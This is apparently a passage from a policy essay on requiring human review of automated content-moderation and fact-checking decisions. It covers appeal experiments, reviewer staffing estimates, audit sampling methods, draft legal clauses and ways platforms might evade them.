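*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people contested automated moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. The experiment measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decisions, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better than offering no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and even the aim of moderating content. An appeal about one post can't resolve those broader objections,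 which may explain the result.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied whether they attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than both the algorithm and the juries. Since juries are also made up of people, expertise seems to have mattered more than human involvement. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

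Neither experiment reproduces the experience of losing an account that holds ten years of photographs, and someone who has lost one may care far more about reaching a person. Still, if agreement with the outcome matters most, a platform will gain more goodwill by correcting its mistakes than by adding a human reviewer who confirms them. It could also gain goodwill by granting appeals it should refuse, which is a reason not to judge an appeal system by user satisfaction.

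Complaints to Appeals Centre Europe give some support to the idea that outcomes matter most. Every week, people with suspended platform accounts write to the Centre to complain about the process, and many of them have a default decision in their favour.

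## How a human review requirement could be written

If a law requires only "human review", a platform can comply by having someone spend fourteen seconds on a decision and click a button. To prevent that, a drafter has to specify which decisions a person must review and when, who that person is, what they see, how much time and power they have, and what the platform must record and publish.

### Choices for the drafter

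The law could require human review of every restriction, every complaint, or only severe penalties such as the loss of an account. It could also let platforms select the doubtful cases for review, as they do now, but that leaves out mistakes to which the software gives a high confidence score. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If a classifier rates the nurse's photograph as 99% likely to break the nudity rule, the photograph never enters the queue of doubtful cases. If the law required human review of every complaint, the nurse could have a person check the photograph whatever its score.

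A drafter could save work by requiring human review only before the platform rejects a complaint. Software could then restore a removed photograph within a second. Anyone who had reported the photograph could complain about its return, and a person would have to review that complaint before the platform rejected it.

Review before a restriction takes effect protects users from mistakes but leaves harmful posts up during the review. Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gave posts by prominent users extra review, had this problem. According to NDTV, the Oversight Board found in 2022 that posts Meta had identified as breaking its rules stayed up when they were most viral, and that Meta had not determined whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. The Board wanted Meta to hide the most serious cases until the review was finished.

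When review happens after removal, the user has to wait for a wrongly removed post to be restored. A two-day wait does little harm if the post is a photograph about breast checks, but a correction about where to vote is useless once the polls have closed. For single posts, review after removal seems reasonable, with a fast track for urgent cases. Before a platform permanently closes an account that someone has used for years, a person should review the decision.

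*The Santa Clara Principles*, which fourteen civil-society organisations rewrote in 2020 and 2021, call for appeals to be reviewed by people who took no part in the original decision and who know the language and cultural context. This is easy to arrange in English, but a platform may employ only two or three suitable people for Maltese, and one of them may have made the original decision. A drafter could also require two reviewers for severe penalties, which would double the labour. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU's rules on AI oversight into questions for employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case.

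Reviewers need the post, the surrounding conversation, the rule and the user's explanation. It is less obvious whether they should see the software's verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about testing software, would have them record their own judgment before seeing it. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in their Verfassungsblog article, want reviewers to understand what triggered the flag so that they can help improve the system. Reviewers can do both if they learn about the trigger only after recording their judgment.

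A minimum time per case would be crude, because an explicit photograph takes seconds to judge and a ten-minute video takes at least ten minutes. A better rule would require platforms to publish review times by type of content and bar them from penalising reviewers for slow cases. Where a person can't have enough time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would treat the action as automation within set limits rather than human review. That would describe much spam removal more accurately.

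The requirement should also specify reviewers' powers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists four that an audit should address: correcting a result, rejecting an output, approving continued operation and stopping the system. The people who restored 210 copies of the Colombian police cartoon, one appeal at a time, could apparently reject outputs but not stop the matching. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A law can provide the power and the information directly, but it can affect self-control and intentions only through things like workload and pay.

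Judging by Meta's record, publication has to be compulsory. Facebook kept separate error rates for its moderators and its automation but refused to give them to the Oversight Board. After the breast-cancer case, the Board asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta reported that it had done so, but the Board later noted that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate full implementation. The Board also reported that Meta, after a feasibility assessment, declined to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person.

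### Whether scale rules out individual review

A common objection is that platforms make far too many decisions for people to review. If a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the staff required is

reviewers = cases per year × minutes per case / (60 × 1,600)

By the European Commission's count, users in the EU contested 165 million decisions in two years, an average of 82.5 million a year. The eight large social media platforms submitted 630 million restrictions to the DSA database in the second half of 2025, or 1.26 billion a year at that rate. Maynard's count for the same half-year implies about 27.6 million rejected complaints.

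| Minutes per case | Rejected complaints only | All contested decisions | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 290 | 430 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 1,150 | 1,700 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 4,300 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 5,800 | 8,600 | 131,000 |

For comparison, Meta has over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram worldwide, and YouTube reported 6,024 moderators in the European reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined. Platforms could therefore have a person spend even ten minutes on every complaint, though they would have to hire people or move them from other work. Careful review of every restriction is close to impossible. If each reviewer cost €60,000 a year, spending two minutes on each contested decision would cost the industry about €100 million a year, and spending ten minutes on each restriction would cost nearly €8 billion.

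Griffin and Stallman say that human review of every contested decision is "neither practical nor desirable". The staffing figures in the table are evidence against the claim that it is impractical. Whether it is desirable depends on whether the reviewers would do any good, which staffing figures can't show.

The figures leave out supervisors, training, quality checks and second opinions. They are also calculated as if any reviewer could take any case, but a platform needs reviewers for each language, even those with few cases. If a better process led three times as many users to complain, spending two minutes on each contested decision would take about 5,200 reviewers.

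The database also seems to omit many restrictions. According to Trujillo and colleagues' tabulation of the same platforms' own reports, the companies took about 794 million actions on their own initiative under their own rules. Reviewing those alone, at two minutes each, would require about 33,000 reviewers.

Grouping identical posts would reduce the work. If each judgment took two minutes and covered ten copies, reviewing all 1.26 billion restrictions would require about 2,600 people. Grouping would save work on spam, but much less on posts whose meaning depends on the caption.

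### Comparing the main proposals

A rule that a person must review every complaint gives the nurse what she wants, but it doesn't help users who never complain, and it doesn't show outsiders how often the software is wrong.

Griffin and Stallman propose replacing the present review workforce with a smaller, better-paid one. Policy experts would review statistically representative samples and give the engineers detailed feedback. Expert staff would also move people and computing power to urgent topics, such as misinformation before a close election, and watch for organised abuse of the complaint system. Anyone who lost an entire account could talk to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. If the account was removed by mistake, staff would also correct the training examples that contributed to the error.

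Those exceptions may turn out to be broad. According to Trujillo and colleagues, more than 75% of Facebook's statements in the DSA database concern accounts, as do 86% of Instagram's. Together, that is about 184 million statements in six months. Most are presumably about fake or spam accounts, but they are labeled only "account". Spending ten minutes on each would take about 38,000 reviewers, so the proposal is affordable only if platforms can reliably tell fake accounts from real ones without a person. A user whom the software mistakes for a bot would fall under the exception, even though that user needs a person to correct the mistake.

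In 2026 the digital-rights group EFF made eight recommendations that would give people a larger role. It says automation should help human moderators and not replace them, users should be able to add context to an appeal, and human moderators should decide appeals promptly. EFF also wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems for bias (especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data), audit their vendors, and publish human rights assessments. It asks lawmakers to avoid requiring automated moderation, even in effect, and not to dictate technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. The point about indirect requirements matters when drafting a rule, because a removal deadline that only software can meet is a requirement to automate. But the recommendations include no numbers. "Help, not replace" could mean that a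 person must make every removal, which would need at least the 26,000 reviewers, or only that people handle the hard cases, which is close to what platforms already say they do.

*The Santa Clara Principles* are more detailed about disclosure. They call for success rates of automated processes by language and type of content, the outcomes of appeals against posts that software flagged, and the number of posts a company restored without an appeal. This last number is useful because it covers errors that no user contested. The Principles state that they are not a template for regulation, and some of the wording would be hard to enforce. For example, they allow a company to automate when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality of the process, which any company can claim to have.

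Agarwal and colleagues supply the missing number by asking for an error budget that the platform declares in advance. Their disclosure profile has eight items:

1. The exact set of decisions, by rule, market, language, product, enforcement method and dates.
2. How many decisions it contains, and how many of them users could contest.
3. How many of those decisions the platform reversed, and how many violations it missed and later confirmed.
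4. The error budget, when the platform set it, whether it did so independently of complaints, and whether it is a firm target or an aspiration.
5. Whether each accuracy figure comes from a sample, from complaints or from assertion.
6. The assumed share of reversals and confirmed misses that were not real admissions of error.
7. The point at which there are too few contestable decisions to reveal a breach.
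8. The result: a breach, no breach found, or uninformative.

They argue that much of this can already be obtained through the EU's templates and that the declared target is the main addition. EU legislators could consider it during the DSA review, which Wei and colleagues note is due in 2027. The profile doesn't require anyone to look at the nurse's photograph, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that it cannot show whether a system discriminates.

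| Proposal | Does a person review the nurse's complaint? | Do outsiders learn the error rate? | Can the platform miss a stated target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every complaint | Yes | No | No |
| Griffin and Stallman | Only by chance, in a sample | Only if the platform publishes the samples | No |
| EFF | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| *The Santa Clara Principles* | Yes | Yes, by language and content | No |
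| Agarwal and colleagues | Not required | Yes, with its source | Yes |

The proposals are mostly compatible. A law could require a person to review each rejected complaint and a sample of everything else, with a declared target for both.

### Making review testable

An auditor can check a platform's precision by re-reviewing a random sample of removals. The sample needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

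where p is the expected precision and e the margin of error. If precision is near 97%, about 1,100 cases estimate it to within one percentage point. If it turns out to be nearer 90%, the same sample is still good to within 1.8 points.

The auditor should draw the sample from the platform's full log, because a platform that chose its own cases could choose easy ones. Two reviewers should judge each case without knowing the original decision or each other's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Some of these reviewers should come from outside the platform, since its own staff may all misread a rule in the same way. The auditor should publish how often the first two reviewers agreed.

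An overall figure can hide bad results in one language. According to Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This could mean that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, which is alarming, or that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is hardly believable. A law should therefore specify the denominator as well as the language.

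Separate samples for 24 languages and ten rules come to about 268,000 cases every six months. With two judges per case and five minutes per judgment, the work would require about 56 full-time people, far fewer than reviewing every complaint would. Where a platform removed only 40 posts under a rule in Maltese, the auditor can check all 40. Estimating misses takes more work, though the stratified samples that Wei and colleagues tested would reduce it.

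Some of the 240 results will look bad by chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, have a 39.7% chance of producing at least one. 240 such tests would produce six false alarms on average. A regulator should therefore respond to a bad result by drawing a larger sample, and treat it as evidence of a problem only if it recurs.

An auditor can test decisions by sampling them at random, and test reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their queue. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss ten planted errors in a row only about once in 1,000 times, so ten are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything. Estimating a team's catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 planted errors, spread across the team. The auditor must also plant correct decisions, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting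 everything.

TSPA warns that planted cases must look exactly like ordinary ones, which is difficult when reviewers normally see the user's history or when an old case involved an imminent danger that has passed. Old cases may also lack new slang and tricks. The planted errors should be plausible, because reviewers easily spot absurd ones.

The records can also be used to check reviewers without planted cases. Suppose a blind sample shows that the software is wrong in 8% of the cases it sends to reviewers, and the reviewers reverse 1% of those cases. Even if every reversal was right, they caught only one error in eight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the reversal rate with the software's measured error rate for this reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone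 should audit a sample of the agreements.

Checking quality does not necessarily improve it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how many cases a higher court later sent back. TSPA says that inspections and appeals can find problems but cannot solve them, and recommends tracing each recurring error to its cause, such as a bad entry in a matching bank.

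### Clauses for moderation

A drafter could combine these ideas as follows. The time limits and thresholds are starting points for negotiation, since no experiment has established the best ones.

1. A decision counts as human only if, before it took effect, a person opened the content, could have decided either way and recorded a judgment. Every other decision counts as automated.
2. A platform may use software to accept a complaint. It may reject a complaint only after a person has examined the content, its context and everything the user submitted. One judgment may cover identical posts if no difference in context matters to the rule.
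3. A platform may not permanently close an account more than 90 days old until a person has examined the evidence and the user has had a chance to reply. It may suspend the account in the meantime.
4. Reviewers must understand the language and the rule, and must have taken no part in the original decision. Neither the platform nor its contractors may penalise them for spending longer on a case or for disagreeing with the software.
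5. Reviewers must record a judgment and a reason before they see the software's verdict or score. They must then record whether seeing it changed their minds.
6. Within 48 hours of reversing a decision, the platform must correct every copy that the same error affected and lift the resulting penalties. After three reversals involving one matched item, it must stop matching that item until a specialist has examined it again.
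7. The platform must log when a reviewer opened and closed each case, what the reviewer could see, and each judgment. A decision without this record counts as automated.
8. Every six months, an independent auditor must arrange blind second judgments on random samples of removals, of content left up, and of accepted and rejected complaints, by rule and language. The auditor must also plant known errors and known correct decisions in the review queue. The platform must publish the results and the method.
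9. Before each six-month period, the platform must declare the highest rates of wrongful removals and misses that it will accept for each rule and language. These must be its internal targets, and it may not calculate its performance from complaint outcomes.
10. A platform that misses a target must publish the cause and a remedy within 30 days. If it misses a target for wrongful removals twice in a row, it may remove content automatically under that rule and language only above a score at which a sample shows that it meets the target.
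11. If a platform does not give a certified dispute body the content in dispute within 30 days, it must carry out the body's default decision, unless the content is illegal.

The 90 days in clause 3 are meant to separate established users from the many fake accounts. Some spammers will buy old accounts, and some honest newcomers will lose their accounts before a person reviews their case. Under clause 2, those newcomers can still get a human review if they complain.

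Clause 10 requires the platform to raise its removal threshold instead of sending every removal to a person, because the reviewers may do worse than the software. The samples of content left up should show how many more violations the software then misses.

Clause 11 gives platforms a reason to find the posts that dispute bodies ask for. It will sometimes restore an account that deserved its suspension, but that seems acceptable because the platform can prevent it by producing the posts.

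Publication under clause 8 also needs a fixed format. In the first standardised DSA reports, some platforms used the wrong codes or wrote percentages where the template required decimals. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each file against the template before publication. They also want explicit definitions of automation, which clause 1 partly provides.

### Clauses for fact-checking

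Fact-checking needs separate clauses because its reviewers must be able to judge evidence.

1. A platform may not label a post false, or reduce its distribution for being false, until a person able to assess the evidence has approved the verdict. Software may choose the claim, gather the evidence and draft the verdict. While a post awaits a verdict, the platform may reduce its distribution for at most 24 hours.
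2. Software may copy a verdict to another post only if that post makes the same claim and presents it as true. If the software cannot tell, a person must decide.
3. Each verdict must state the exact claim, link to the evidence and give the date on which the checker last examined it. Checkers must be able to answer that there is not enough evidence yet.
4. The checker must reopen a verdict when important evidence changes. If the verdict changes, the platform must correct every copied label within 24 hours, end any reduced distribution and notify the users who received the label.
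5. A complaint about a verdict must go to someone who can assess the evidence and did not approve the original.
6. A platform that publishes an automated verdict nobody has approved must say so, link to the sources and leave the post's distribution unchanged.

If the council later corrects its accounts, readers can see from the date that the verdict on the libraries relied on the old accounts, and the platform's staff can tell which labels to change.

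Requiring human approval limits how many claims a platform can check. If one verdict takes four hours, a full-time checker completes 400 a year, and 1,000 checkers complete 400,000. X users sent Grok and Perplexity about 1.67 million English-language requests in well under a year, so most claims would never get an approved verdict. Clause 6 lets a chatbot answer the rest. This seems better than banning chatbot answers, because people asked for the answer and a bad one does not hide anybody's post.

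Community notes fall between the two, because raters' votes measure agreement more than truth. Raters' approval could be enough for a note that only adds context, but it should not be enough to reduce a post's distribution.

The limit on copying is the easiest part to test, because an auditor can sample posts with copied labels. The 24-hour limit is harder to defend. Many checks take longer than a day, so a false rumour may reach people again before anyone rules on it. But a longer limit would leave some true posts hidden because of a prediction. A legislature might reasonably allow more time where a false claim could cause physical harm.

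### Evasion

Platforms that dislike the clauses will look for ways around them, and the easiest is to tell reviewers to hurry. Reviewers could then enter a guess as their first judgment and change it when they see the software's verdict, which would technically satisfy clause 5. The log would show that they changed their minds whenever they disagreed with the software, and planted errors would show that they caught very few mistakes. Planted errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them, so the auditor should write them and keep them secret from the managers too.

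A platform could also declare an error budget so generous that it would never exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring the published target to be the one the company uses internally, with a public reason for any change. A company could still loosen its internal target, so a law could also require automated removals to be at least as accurate as human reviewers' removals, with both tested on the same sample. Facebook (2021) said in its response to the Oversight Board that it typically launched automated removals once they met this standard. The reviewers in the comparison would need adequate time, because a platform could lower the standard by rushing them.

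A subtler way for a platform to meet its target is to redefine the categories. Suppose it makes 400,000 hate-speech removals, of which 20,000 are wrongful. Its error rate is 5%, which misses a target of 3%. If it merges hate speech with 600,000 spam removals, of which 6,000 are wrongful, the combined rate is 2.6%, and it meets the target without correcting any mistakes. The law should therefore set the categories as well as the targets, and require the platform to report under both the old and new categories for a year after any change.

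A platform can also change the rule, for example by dropping the exemption for medical images. A regulator that objected would be deciding what the platform must host, and that requires a different and more contentious kind of law. But the auditor can judge the same sample under both versions of the rule and publish how much of the improvement came from the rule change.

A platform can easily make its complaint figures look better by granting fewer appeals. Clause 8 addresses this by requiring a review of a sample of rejected complaints. If a platform rejects a million complaints and reviewers find that 15% of a sample of 1,100 were wrongly rejected, the total number of wrong rejections is roughly 130,000 to 170,000. A platform might instead discourage complaints by hiding the form, which is why Agarwal and colleagues want it to report how many decisions users could contest. They also say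 that any fall in the number of reversals needs an explanation.

A platform could also evade the requirement in the opposite way, by having software accept nearly every complaint so that few need human review. This would please users whose posts are restored, but not the people those posts harass. Checking a sample of accepted complaints would reveal the problem, and the people who reported the posts could also complain.

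The most likely way for a platform to evade a review requirement for fact-checks is to change the label. If its software may not write "false" without human approval, the platform could have it write "disputed" or "readers should be careful" instead. Clause 1 should therefore cover any label that tells readers to doubt a claim. Platforms could also have a tired fact-checker approve hundreds of drafts a day, so auditors should plant wrong drafts among them to test whether the fact-checker catches the errors.

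### Small platforms, moderators and delay

Small platforms would find the statistical requirements harder to meet than the human review. A forum that removes 200 posts a month and receives ten complaints could spend five minutes on each complaint in 50 minutes a month. Having two judges each review a sample of 1,100 removals would take about 183 hours, and the sample would include nearly all of the 1,200 removals the forum makes in six months. A legislature could apply the complaint clauses widely and keep audits, planted errors and error budgets for the largest platforms. *The Santa Clara Principles* make a similar division, with general principles for everyone and detailed ones mainly for the largest or most mature companies. EU law gives another reason for this division because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an unduly burdensome reporting duty would interfere disproportionately with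 the freedom to conduct a business.

More review exposes more people to horrible material. Griffin and Stallman find it remarkable that the DSA contains almost no rules on moderators' pay, training or working conditions, given how much work it may create for them. A law that requires reviewers should therefore also require decent pay, counselling, limits on daily hours with graphic content and the right to refuse a case. The law can also reduce exposure. Software can confirm that an image is an exact copy of a known image of child abuse, so nobody needs to look at it again, and planted cases can mostly use text. Reviewing only complaints requires far fewer people than reviewing every restriction, so fewer people are distressed.

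The moderation clauses mostly don't slow removal, because they let platforms act before a person reviews the decision. Even an established account can be suspended during the review. Users have to wait for an answer, and a deadline of, say, seven days would limit that wait. *The Santa Clara Principles* suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive posts, such as political content during an election, and for people who may be the target of an abusive takedown campaign.

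Such campaigns can also be used to overwhelm reviewers. If 50,000 people file the same complaint about one post, reviewing each complaint separately would take nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes each. Under clause 2, one reviewer can judge the post once and apply the decision to every complaint that raises the same point.
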